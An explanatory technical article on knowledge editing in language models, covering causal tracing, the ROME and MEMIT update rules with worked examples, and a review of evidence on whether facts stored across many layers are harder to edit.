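# Why some stored facts in language models are easier to edit than others: how widely a fact is stored and how hard it is to change

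## How a language model stores a fact and how the fact is edited

Knowledge editing means changing a single fact inside a trained language model without retraining the model. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the text so far, and it learns many facts in the process. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is located in", for example, such a model will usually continue with "Paris". Some of what it learns is wrong or goes out of date, and retraining a large model for every correction would be far too expensive. An editing method calculates a small change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training), chosen to change one answer and leave the others as they were.

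Some facts are easier to edit than others. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues compared editing methods on 27 kinds of fact, and every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays. One explanation is that a fact stored in a few layers of the network should be easier to change than one spread over many, because there are fewer places to alter. Rival explanations are that an edit overrides the old answer wherever it is stored, that the difficulty comes from the fact's content and how often it appeared in training, or that it comes from overlap with other facts. To weigh these explanations, we need to know what it means for a layer to store a fact, how researchers measure this, and what an edit does to the weights.

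Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). The order matters because a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Changing both takes two edits.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. Editing studies often use GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights. Both are far smaller than the systems of 2026, but researchers can inspect their internals and edit them thousands of times.

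A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds two things to the vector at each position. One, $a$, is the output of the layer's attention part. The other, $m$, is the output of its feed-forward part, usually called the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron). If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, the layer changes it by

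$$h_i^{(l)} - h_i^{(l-1)} = m_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)}.$$

The running vector $h$, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each of its several attention heads computes how much weight to give every earlier token, then adds a transformed mix of those tokens' vectors to the current one. The MLP layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

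Each attention head and MLP layer adds its output to a running total, so the final score for "Paris" is a sum of their contributions, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* explains (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The architecture allows one layer to supply nearly all of that sum, or twenty layers to supply a little each.

### Recalling where the Eiffel Tower is

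Researchers understand fairly well how "Paris" gets into that sum for simple facts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by switching off parts of the computation and checking what stopped working. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

Recall begins at the last token of the subject, here "Tower", which is the first position where the whole name is available. Across the early and middle layers, the MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at that position, whether or not the prompt requires it. For example, if we read GPT-2's layer 40 vector for "Iron Man" as a prediction, the highest-scoring tokens include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues measured the share of the top 50 tokens that occur in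 Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, and found that it came close to half in the upper layers. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

Meanwhile, attention carries the relation, "is located in", to the final position of the prompt. Later, in the middle and upper layers, attention heads there read the loaded vector at "Tower" and extract the attribute that fits the relation. Blocking these heads from attending to the subject's tokens at those layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The heads do select the attribute, since the right answer ranked around 1,000th among all tokens on average in the subject's own vector but first in the attention output. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer produced the final answer as its top token for 68.2% of the prompts, compared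 with 31.3% for the MLP layers.

Attention heads also store some facts, alongside the MLP layers. In the same experiments, some attention head had the link from subject to answer in its own weights in about 30% of the GPT-2 extractions and 39% of those in GPT-J. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) further divides the late heads into heads that attend to the subject and promote its attributes, heads that attend to the relation and promote any answer of the right type (any sport, for example), and mixed heads that do both. The correct answer scores highest because the outputs of these heads add up.

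### An MLP layer as a memory

Most editing methods change MLP weights, and they rest on a particular reading of what those weights do. An MLP layer contains two matrices. Leaving out some normalisation, it multiplies the incoming vector $h$ by the first matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number, and multiplies the result by the second matrix:

$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h), \qquad m = Wk.$$

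Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the feed-forward layer as a lookup. Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching column of $W$ is the value the layer adds when the pattern occurs. They took 160 keys from a 16-layer model, and graduate students examined the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. The students found a recognisable pattern for every key, such as passages ending in a time range or passages about television shows. However, a layer's prediction usually comes from many key-value entries combined. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 entries, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual entry.

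The editing methods ROME and MEMIT therefore use a coarser version of the same idea. They treat the whole vector $k$ as the key and the whole output $Wk$ as the value. $W$ is then a single memory that maps many keys to many values at once, all of them superimposed in the same numbers. For the Eiffel Tower, $k$ is the pattern that arises at the token "Tower", and $Wk$ is the bundle of information that the layer adds there. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the "keys" and "values" that appear in descriptions of attention.)

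### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find which MLP layer stores a fact. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt.

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in "The Eiffel Tower is located in", records every vector at every layer, and notes the probability of "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The probability of "Paris" drops.
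3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one chosen token and layer the researcher overwrites the vector with its copy from the clean run. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

If the probability of "Paris" recovers, the restored vector carried information that the answer depends on. The tracing effect of the vector at token $i$ and layer $l$ is the size of the recovery:

$$\text{tracing effect} = P\big(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, h_i^{(l)}\big) - P\big(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r\big).$$

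Noise lowers the probability of the answer more for some facts than for others. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore divide the tracing effect, the rise in probability when a vector is restored, by the drop that the noise caused, $P(o \mid s, r) - P(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$. The result is 0 if restoring the vector does nothing and 1 if it returns the probability to its original value. In their Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layer raised it to 0.6, the tracing effect would be 0.599 and its fractional version 0.599/0.922, or about 0.65.

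Meng and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. Noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and restoring vectors in either of two places in the network recovered a good part of the loss. One was the final token in the last layers, as expected, since the prediction comes from there. The other was the last subject token in the middle layers, where restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average.

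They then restored only the MLP outputs, or only the attention outputs. Restoring one layer's output at a time had almost no effect. They concluded that the information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten consecutive layers together. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs only 1.6. In a further test, they restored a clean vector while holding the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers no longer brought back the answer, while vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect. So the MLP layers in between must be necessary for recalling the fact.

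Causal tracing measures activations, the vectors that pass through the network on one prompt. The claim that the weights of the same layers hold the fact is an inference from these measurements. The results also change with the wording of the prompt and the settings of the method. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports peaks for the Eiffel Tower at layers 16, 12 and 20 under three phrasings. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing results do not predict which edits succeed.

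### ROME: rewriting one layer

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) comes from the same 2022 paper as causal tracing and began as a test of the tracing results. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, it should be possible to pick one of these layers, the edit layer, and write an arbitrary new fact into it. They chose layer 18 for GPT-2 XL.

Suppose the new fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. ROME needs a key $k_*$ that represents the subject and a value $v_*$ that represents the new information. To get the key, ROME runs the model on texts that end in "The Eiffel Tower", records $k$ at the last subject token in the edit layer, and averages the results. The texts start with different random words so that the key does not depend on one context.

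ROME finds the value by optimisation, keeping the model's weights fixed. It replaces the edit layer's output at "Tower" with a free vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is $-\log P(\text{Rome})$ for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", averaged over the random openings, which falls as "Rome" becomes more probable. The second penalises any shift in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the edit does not also make the model describe the tower as a restaurant or a university. The best $z$ becomes the value $v_*$.

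What remains is to change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$ and everything else moves as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the memory and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME looks for the matrix $W'$ that minimises $\lVert W'K - V \rVert^2$ subject to the condition $W'k_* = v_*$. This is a textbook least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

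- $W$ is the edit layer's second matrix before the edit, and $W'$ is the same matrix afterwards.
- $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value we want for the subject and the value the layer gives now.
- $C = KK^{\top}$ records which directions the existing keys use, and how heavily. Nobody has the full list of keys, so ROME estimates $C$ from 100,000 keys collected on Wikipedia text.
- $C^{-1}k_*$ is the subject's key, reweighted to favour directions that other keys seldom use.
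- $\Lambda$ is the gap, scaled so that $W'k_*$ comes out at exactly $v_*$.

The change is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one, hence the name.

Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let the first number of a value be evidence for "Paris" and the second evidence for "Rome". Suppose the memory holds the Louvre with key $(1,0)$, which comes up four times in the sample text, and the Champs-Élysées with key $(0,1)$, which comes up once. Both have the value $(1,0)$, meaning Paris. Then

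$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the Eiffel Tower's key be $k_* = (1,1)$, so that it overlaps with both. At present $Wk_* = (2,0)$, which is firmly Paris, and we want $v_* = (0,2)$. The gap is $(-2,2)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\,1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is $1.25$, so $\Lambda = (-1.6,\,1.6)$. The new matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-0.4 & -1.6\\ 0.4 & 1.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.6\\ 0.4 & 1.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

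Now $W'k_* = (0,2)$, as required. The Louvre's value has moved from $(1,0)$ to $(0.6,\,0.4)$, so the model still places it in Paris, but less strongly. The Champs-Élysées has moved to $(-0.6,\,1.6)$, so the model now places it in Rome. Editors worry about this kind of damage, and the formula shows its source. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which measures how much $k$ overlaps with the edited subject's key after the reweighting. $C$ shifts the damage onto rarely used keys. If we had used the identity matrix instead, both neighbours would have moved to $(0,1)$, and the model would have placed the Louvre in Rome as well.

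ROME chooses $v_*$ so that the whole model outputs "Rome", then computes the gap between $v_*$ and the edit layer's current output. It does not trace which layers produced "Paris", and it leaves the other layers' contributions in place.

### MEMIT: dividing the change among several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues report in the MEMIT paper that after ROME made 10,000 edits in a row to GPT-J, the new object was more probable than the old one in only 50.2% of cases. MEMIT inserts thousands of facts together and spreads each one over several layers. For GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where the MLP layers had the largest role in the paper's tracing experiments.

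It starts at the top of the range. For each fact, MEMIT finds by gradient descent the vector $z$ that the residual stream should hold at the last subject token after layer 8, if the model is to give the new answer. The difference $z - h^{(8)}$ is the change that the six layers must produce between them. MEMIT then goes upward from layer 3, and at layer $l$ asks the MLP layer to supply

$$\frac{z - h^{(8)}}{8 - l + 1}.$$

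MEMIT spreads each edit over six layers, starting with layer 3, whose weights it edits to produce a sixth of the required change. It then runs the model again to measure how much of the change is still missing, and edits layer 4 to produce a fifth of that, layer 5 to produce a quarter of what is then left, and so on until layer 8, which is edited to produce all that remains. If every layer produced exactly its target, each would contribute one sixth of the total. MEMIT divides the change evenly because earlier work had suggested that smaller changes to any one set of weights make an edit more robust. The division isn't based on measurements of how a given fact is distributed, and the same six layers are used for every fact.

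Within a layer the update resembles ROME's, but it is softer. If the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts and the columns of $R$ are the gaps to close, the change to the layer's matrix is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ plays the part of $C$, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the old memories count. ROME forces the new value in exactly, whereas MEMIT treats old and new facts as competing demands and minimises the total error, the difference on which *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) builds its comparison of the two. With the toy numbers above and $C_0 = C$, the softer rule would close only five ninths of the gap, leaving the Eiffel Tower at about $(0.89,\,1.11)$, barely in Rome.

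The compromise works well at scale. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had made the new object more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% with reworded prompts. With only a handful of edits, ROME generalized to reworded prompts slightly better than MEMIT. "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" attributes this to ROME's exact constraint. MEMIT did better on every measure when it edited more layers, and considerably worse when it edited late MLP layers instead.

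Both methods date from 2022, and later methods have refined their update rules. In 2026 the usual choices include MEMIT and successors such as AlphaEdit, which *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) lists as representative of the "locate-then-edit" family. They also include constrained fine-tuning, trained editor networks and external memories, which *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes.

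### Scoring an edit

An edit should change the answer to the prompt it targets, carry over to other wordings, and leave similar subjects alone. Each demand has its score. Write $P$ for the model's probabilities before the edit, $P'$ for those afterwards, and $o^*$ for the new object ("Rome"). In the versions that Hase and colleagues use, the rewrite score is

$$\frac{P'(o^* \mid s, r) - P(o^* \mid s, r)}{1 - P(o^* \mid s, r)},$$

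the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest gain possible. If "Rome" goes from 0.02 to 0.90, the rewrite score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. The paraphrase score is the same fraction with a reworded relation $r'$ in place of $r$ ("is situated in" for "is located in"), averaged over the available rewordings. The neighborhood score uses a similar subject $s'$, such as the Louvre, for which the old answer is still correct:

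$$1 - \frac{\lvert P'(o^* \mid s', r) - P(o^* \mid s', r)\rvert}{0.5 + \lvert P(o^* \mid s', r) - 0.5\rvert}.$$

The denominator is again the largest possible change from the starting point. A score of 1 means the probability the model gives "Rome" for the neighbour did not change. If that probability rises from 0.02 to 0.20, the score is about 0.82.

The ROME and MEMIT papers mostly report cruder scores under similar names, which give the percentage of prompts on which the new object is more probable than the old one or, for neighbours, less probable. A Louvre prompt that ends up with "Rome" at 0.20 and "Paris" at 0.70 counts as a complete success by the percentage measure but as some damage by the graded one. Percentages also cluster near 100%, which leaves very little room to show that one fact is harder to edit than another. On single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% on the edited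 prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. On neighbours it scored 75.4%, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model.

Nearly all the test facts come from two datasets. One is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false one to replace it, for instance that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow rather than Ankara. Each record also includes two paraphrased prompts, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects (here, other organisations based in Ankara) and some openings for free text. The paraphrases can be hard to follow because many begin with an irrelevant sentence. In one, a remark about the Indomalayan realm comes just before a prompt for an American football player's position.

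The older set, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions and true answers, such as the year the Panzer 58 tank was commissioned. Each record also has one rewording of the question and one unrelated question to check whether the edit damaged other facts. That check is weak because the unrelated question can be about anything, while bad edits mostly damage closely related facts. On GPT-2 XL, the unedited model and every method the ROME paper tested scored between 23% and 25% on this check.

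The datasets also differ in what an edit has to do. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL answered only 22% of the zsRE questions correctly, so most zsRE edits add an answer where the model had no correct one to replace. CounterFact edits are meant to replace a true fact the model already holds, but the unedited model rated the false object above the true one in 22% of the records, and it is doubtful that it held the true fact in those cases. Hase and colleagues first dropped the facts their model could not complete correctly, which left 652. A test of whether widely stored facts resist editing needs the same filter, because a fact the model never learned has no location to measure.

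## The case that facts stored in few layers are easier to edit

The idea that editing depends on where a fact is stored goes back to the ROME paper, in which Meng and colleagues reported evidence that facts correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations". *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes this phrase as the theoretical basis for precise editing. The phrase combines two claims. The location claim is that an edit works best at the layers where the model stores the fact. The difficulty claim is that facts stored in fewer layers are easier to edit.

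Whether edits work best in the layers that store a fact is a separate question from whether facts stored in fewer layers are easier to edit. If a model stored every fact in the same six layers, edits might well work best there, but the number of layers could not explain why some facts are harder to edit than others. Conversely, facts stored in fewer layers might be easier to edit even if edits to other layers worked just as well.

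*EtCon* (2025) gives evidence only about location. It compares the same editing method at three blocks of layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Edits in layers 7 to 11 scored 63.1% on reworded prompts, compared with 58.3% for layers 12 to 16 and 53.2% for layers 17 to 21. The deeper edits also did more damage to other facts. The paper suggests that this happens because old knowledge left in the shallow layers conflicts with new knowledge written in deeper ones. This may be right, but the experiment did not measure where the model stored any of these facts. Another possibility is that some attention heads have already read the subject's vector by layer 17, so a change there comes too late to affect them. On the edited prompts themselves, the early block did slightly worse than the other two (73.5%, against 78.1% and 76.7%).

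A fair test of whether facts stored in more layers are harder to edit would use one model, one editing method applied at the same layers, and facts that the model knows equally well. If the claim is right, when more layers supply the old answer, an edit will need a larger change, or its result will be less complete or more damaging.

### Three meanings of "localized"

Researchers use the word "localized" for at least three different properties of a fact.

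- **Representational localization** means that we can read the fact off a small part of the network. For example, a simple classifier trained on one layer's vectors might recover "Paris".
- **Causal localization** means that interfering with a small part of the network changes the answer. Causal tracing looks for this.
- **Editable localization** means that changing the weights in a small region changes the fact, without disturbing what the model says about other things.

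A fact can have one of these properties and lack the others. A classifier may recover information that the model never uses. An edit may succeed in a region that contributed nothing to the old answer, so a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored there. To show that a region is special, we have to compare it with other regions, using the same method and the same limit on the size of the change.

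According to the difficulty claim, a fact's representational or causal localization predicts its editable localization. Hase and colleagues compared causal and editable localization directly, and of the three possible pairs, this one now has the most evidence. Representational and editable localization are the least studied pair, and no study has rigorously measured all three properties on the same facts.

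### Split storage and duplicated storage

"Stored in many layers" can also mean two things. The fact may be split across layers, so that the model needs all of them, or duplicated, so that any one of several layers or paths can supply it.

Split and duplicated storage lead to nearly opposite predictions. If the model splits a fact over nine layers, an editor can break it at any of them. Wide storage should then make the old answer easier to remove, and the location claim implies only that the edit should fall on one of the nine. If the model duplicates the fact over nine layers, clearing one copy leaves eight that still supply the old answer. No single layer is then the right place to edit, and the editor has to change every copy, outweigh the copies, or intervene after their outputs combine. The difficulty claim therefore makes most sense for duplicated storage.

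Real models seem to combine split and duplicated storage. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let the chosen layers process Merkel's vector and gave the layers in between vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates instead. If the model still answered "German", the layers in between were unnecessary. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each. In most cases the minimal set contained several layers, and removing any of them lost the answer, as in split storage. But for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen3, they also found a different set of layers that could produce the same answer, as in duplicated storage.

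Hochman and colleagues did not edit any facts, and they caution that the model may not normally use the alternative sets. But they suggest that an edit can work outside the layers that tracing identifies because it only has to intervene at a step the computation needs.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a puzzle about duplicated facts. When researchers switch off a layer, later layers increase their contributions and partly restore the output, an effect called self-repair. ROME's single-layer edits still override a fact on the prompts they target, which is hard to explain if the model can reach that fact by several routes. If wider storage makes facts harder to edit, the difficulty must usually take some form other than the edit failing outright.

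### A toy example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old answer leads the new one by 9 units at the output, and that this lead is the sum of the layers' contributions. For a concentrated fact, one layer contributes 8 units and the rest of the network contributes 1. For a spread fact, nine layers contribute 1 unit each. The editor may change only one layer and wants the new answer to lead by 1.

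| | Concentrated fact | Spread fact |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer's lead before the edit | 9 | 9 |
| Edited layer's share of it | 8 | 1 |
| Lead left if that share is removed | 1 | 8 |
| Output the edited layer needs | −2 | −9 |
| Change in the edited layer's output | −10 | −10 |

Removing the edited layer's contribution changes neither answer, though it comes much closer to doing so for the concentrated fact. An edit that can write a signal of any size changes both. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if edits succeed just as often on facts spread across many layers.

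The addition alone does not imply that the more widely stored fact needs a larger update. In ROME and MEMIT, the weight change depends on the gap between the wanted and the current output, which is 10 units for both facts. After the edit, though, the layer has to favour the new answer by 2 units for the fact stored in few layers and by 9 units for the widely stored one.

The spread fact would need a larger update only under a further assumption, which self-repair could provide. If each of the eight unedited layers that hold the spread fact raised its output by half a unit in response to the edit, the edit would have to add another 4 units, for a total change of 14. There may also be a limit on how strongly one layer can favour an answer, in which case an edit to the spread fact would reach that limit first.

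The example also suggests that spread could affect whether an edit still works when the prompt is reworded. Suppose a reworded prompt matches the edited key less well, so that the edited layer produces only 60% of its new output, while the other layers are unchanged. For the concentrated fact, the edited layer contributes −1.2 to the old answer's lead and the other layers contribute 1, so the new answer still leads by 0.2. For the spread fact, the contributions are −5.4 and 8, so the old answer leads by 2.6. The concentrated edit works as long as the edited layer produces more than 50% of its new output, while the spread edit needs more than 89%. On these assumptions, we should look for the effect of spread in the paraphrase score before the rewrite score.

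The spread fact here is duplicated, since any one of its nine layers is enough to keep the old answer ahead of the new one. But if a third answer had 8.5 units from elsewhere, the old answer would lead it by only half a unit, and losing any of the nine layers would put the third answer ahead. Every layer would then be necessary, and the fact would be very easy to dislodge. So the same nine contributions can count as duplicated or split storage, depending on the strength of the competing answers.

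The effects of editing separate layers do not simply add up in real models, either. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examined one side effect of MEMIT, a fall in what the paper calls the dispersion ratio. Applying the updates to five layers one at a time produced falls totaling about 0.03, while applying all five together lowered the ratio by 0.38. This result concerns a side effect of editing, not the edited answer itself, but it is a reason to distrust any argument that adds up the effects of individual layers.

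### Editing a rule in two places

If some knowledge sits in several places, editing all of them should help. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tried this with rules from mathematics and physics. They collected 200 and wrote each as a formula, a description in words, and a worked instance. One edit changes the geometric mean of $a$ and $b$ from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$, so 16 and 9 now give 5.

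Causal tracing located formulas and descriptions in earlier layers than instances. In GPT-J, restoring the vectors for formulas and descriptions had the largest effect at layers 2 to 4, while restoring those for instances had the largest effect at layers 13 to 15. Three other models showed a similar separation. Wang and colleagues therefore adapted MEMIT to make one shared update for formulas and descriptions in the early layers and another for instances in the middle layers.

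In Qwen2-7B, the score for "rule understanding", which measures whether the new rule holds across all three forms, rose from 19.6% with ordinary MEMIT to 87.6%. The score for applying the rule to numerical instances rose from 39.9% to 64.6%.

However, most of the first gain had little to do with layers. The MEMIT baseline edited each form independently, while the new method edited all three together. When Wang and colleagues edited all three forms but put every update in the same fixed block of layers, rule understanding already reached 82.5%. Keeping the updates separate but moving them to the layers that tracing had picked out added only about 2 points. This change helped more with numerical instances, raising the score from 50.6% to 63.9%. In LLaMA-3-8B, the same change added about 5 points on instances and 2 on rule understanding.

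This experiment modestly supports the location claim. It provides little evidence about the difficulty claim, because it compared forms of the same rule and did not sort rules by how widely the model stores them. A formula and a worked instance may also be separate pieces of knowledge, like a fact and its reversal, rather than one piece stored in two places.

### Editing low and high layers together

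Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, made a similar argument for ordinary facts. They pointed out that causal tracing shows how a model produces the old answer, while the goal of editing is to make it produce a new one. So they tracked both answers through LLaMA-7B on 10,000 prompts by converting each layer's vector into a ranking of all possible next tokens.

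In the low layers, the old answer rose in rank at the last subject token, while the new answer barely moved. In the middle layers, both answers rose at the final position, presumably because attention extracts every candidate that fits the relation. They diverged again in the early high layers, where the old answer gained probability and the new one lost it. Shi and colleagues concluded that an edit should change the low and high layers but not the middle ones. Their method, JEEP, computes both changes together so that they don't interfere with each other.

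The test used 10,000 edits to LLaMA-7B, with CounterFact-style facts. The overall score below is the harmonic mean of three success rates, for edited prompts, rewordings and neighbouring facts.

| Layers edited | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Neighbours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 89.8% | 56.6% | 60.7% | 66.3 |
| Low only | 98.4% | 80.6% | 76.3% | 84.1 |
| Both (JEEP) | 99.8% | 85.4% | 75.7% | 85.9 |

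Adding the high layers helped most on rewordings, as we would expect if the unedited layers had been restoring the old answer. But PMET, another method that edits only low layers, scored 86.2% on rewordings in the same test, slightly above JEEP. Adding the high layers also helped only when the changes to the two sites were coordinated. When Shi and colleagues worked out the two changes separately, the overall score was 83.3, lower than for the low layers alone.

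JEEP compares editing methods by their average results on the same 10,000 facts, which would hide any differences in how widely those facts are stored. To help test the claim that widely stored facts are harder to edit, researchers could check whether those facts gained most from the second site.

### Do models with concentrated storage edit better?

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) state the hypothesis most explicitly in *Moir*, when comparing models. They mainly wanted to protect a model's other abilities during editing. They estimated the matrix $C$, which records the existing keys, from text the model generates instead of from Wikipedia. To choose which layers to edit, they also ran causal tracing on 100 CounterFact prompts in each model. Qwen3-8B showed by far the strongest effects, which they took to suggest "highly localized factual storage, favorable for precise editing".

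The first problem with this inference is that the effects are strong but spread over several layers. Kwon and colleagues describe fractional tracing effects above 0.8 across layers 8 to 17, but their detailed results show this only for layers 8 and 12 to 16. The other four layers are between 0.70 and 0.79. In Llama-3.1-8B, the narrowest of the three models, four layers have an effect more than half the model's peak. Qwen3 and OLMo2-7B each have at least ten such layers. Hochman and colleagues also found longer minimal paths in Qwen3 than in Llama, averaging 7.97 layers against 5.91.

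These widths only indirectly measure how many layers store a fact. Restoring the vector at layer 14 also restores everything that layers 1 to 13 added to it, so a large effect shows that the information is available at layer 14, but an earlier layer may have supplied it. The Qwen3 averages also come from only 41 usable prompts.

The second problem is that Qwen3 is not consistently easier to edit. The table compares the instruction-tuned models when $C$ comes from Wikipedia, the usual source. The percentages are the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model ranks first. AlphaEdit confines each change to directions the existing keys do not use.

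| | OLMo2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak fractional tracing effect | 0.31 | 0.34 | 1.11 |
| Layers above half the peak | at least 10 | 4 | at least 10 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 edits at once | 89.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| The same, reworded prompts | 51.5% | 78.3% | 57.7% |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 edits in sequence | 71.8% | 69.0% | 98.1% |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 edits in sequence | 72.5% | 82.9% | 81.4% |

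With MEMIT, Qwen3 and Llama tie on the edited prompts, and Llama scores about 20 points higher on reworded prompts. This would fit the hypothesis if we measured concentration by width, because Llama is the narrowest. But Llama comes last after 1,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits. When Kwon and colleagues made sequential edits with MEMIT, Llama broke down completely within about 200 edits, while Qwen3 still scored 98.5% after 1,000.

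Qwen3's edits are not reliably more precise either. After 5,000 AlphaEdit edits in sequence, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 88.2% to 0.2%, while OLMo2 still scored 73.9% and Llama 66.4%. But after 5,000 MEMIT edits at once, Qwen3 scored 31.9% and the other two scored below 1%.

So which model looks easiest to edit depends on the method and the number of edits, and neither the height nor the width of the tracing peak predicts it. Even a consistent ranking would have been weak evidence, because there are only three models and they also differ in training data, size and the layers that Kwon and colleagues edited, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of how widely facts are stored.

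### Evidence closer to individual facts

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) compares facts inserted by editing with facts learned in original training, within the same model. Further training on another task erases the inserted facts more easily. They survive better if that training skips the edited layer and changes layers further away, but the choice of layers matters less for the original facts. The proposed explanation is that an inserted fact is concentrated in the edited layer, while an original fact is probably spread across several.

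We would expect this if widely stored facts are harder to change, counting accidental loss as a kind of change. But the idea that the original facts are stored more widely is a hypothesis, not a measured result. The difference could also arise because the model learned the original facts from many phrasings, while the editor often inserts a fact through just one.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, came closer to comparing facts directly. They studied single neurons, each of which corresponds to one key-value entry in an MLP layer. For each fact, they worded the question in several ways and found the neurons that contributed most to the answer each time. They called a fact consistent if these were much the same neurons for every wording, as with Suleiman I's position as shah, and inconsistent if they changed with the wording, as with Christoph Ahlhaus's position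 as mayor. In LLaMA3-8B, the same 77% of facts were inconsistent under three different methods of finding the neurons.

They then tried to erase facts by setting the relevant weights to zero. When they used only the neurons for one wording, erasure worked about equally well on that wording for consistent facts (a score of 0.28) and inconsistent ones (0.34). On other wordings, the score was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. This matches the toy example, where spread makes little difference to the edited prompt but a large difference to rewordings.

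Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the second score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 105%. For consistent facts, perplexity rose by 18%. Replacing facts instead of erasing them gave similar results, with perplexity rising by 93% for inconsistent facts and 22% for consistent ones.

This appears to be the best evidence for the difficulty claim, but it has serious limits. Chen and colleagues counted neurons rather than layers, and a fact's neurons could change from wording to wording while staying in the same layer. The comparison is also partly circular because a fact counts as inconsistent when its wordings share few neurons. Its combined set of neurons therefore tends to be larger, and zeroing more neurons naturally does more damage. Chen and colleagues also speculate that the model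 may have learned the consistent facts best, in which case familiarity could explain the difference.

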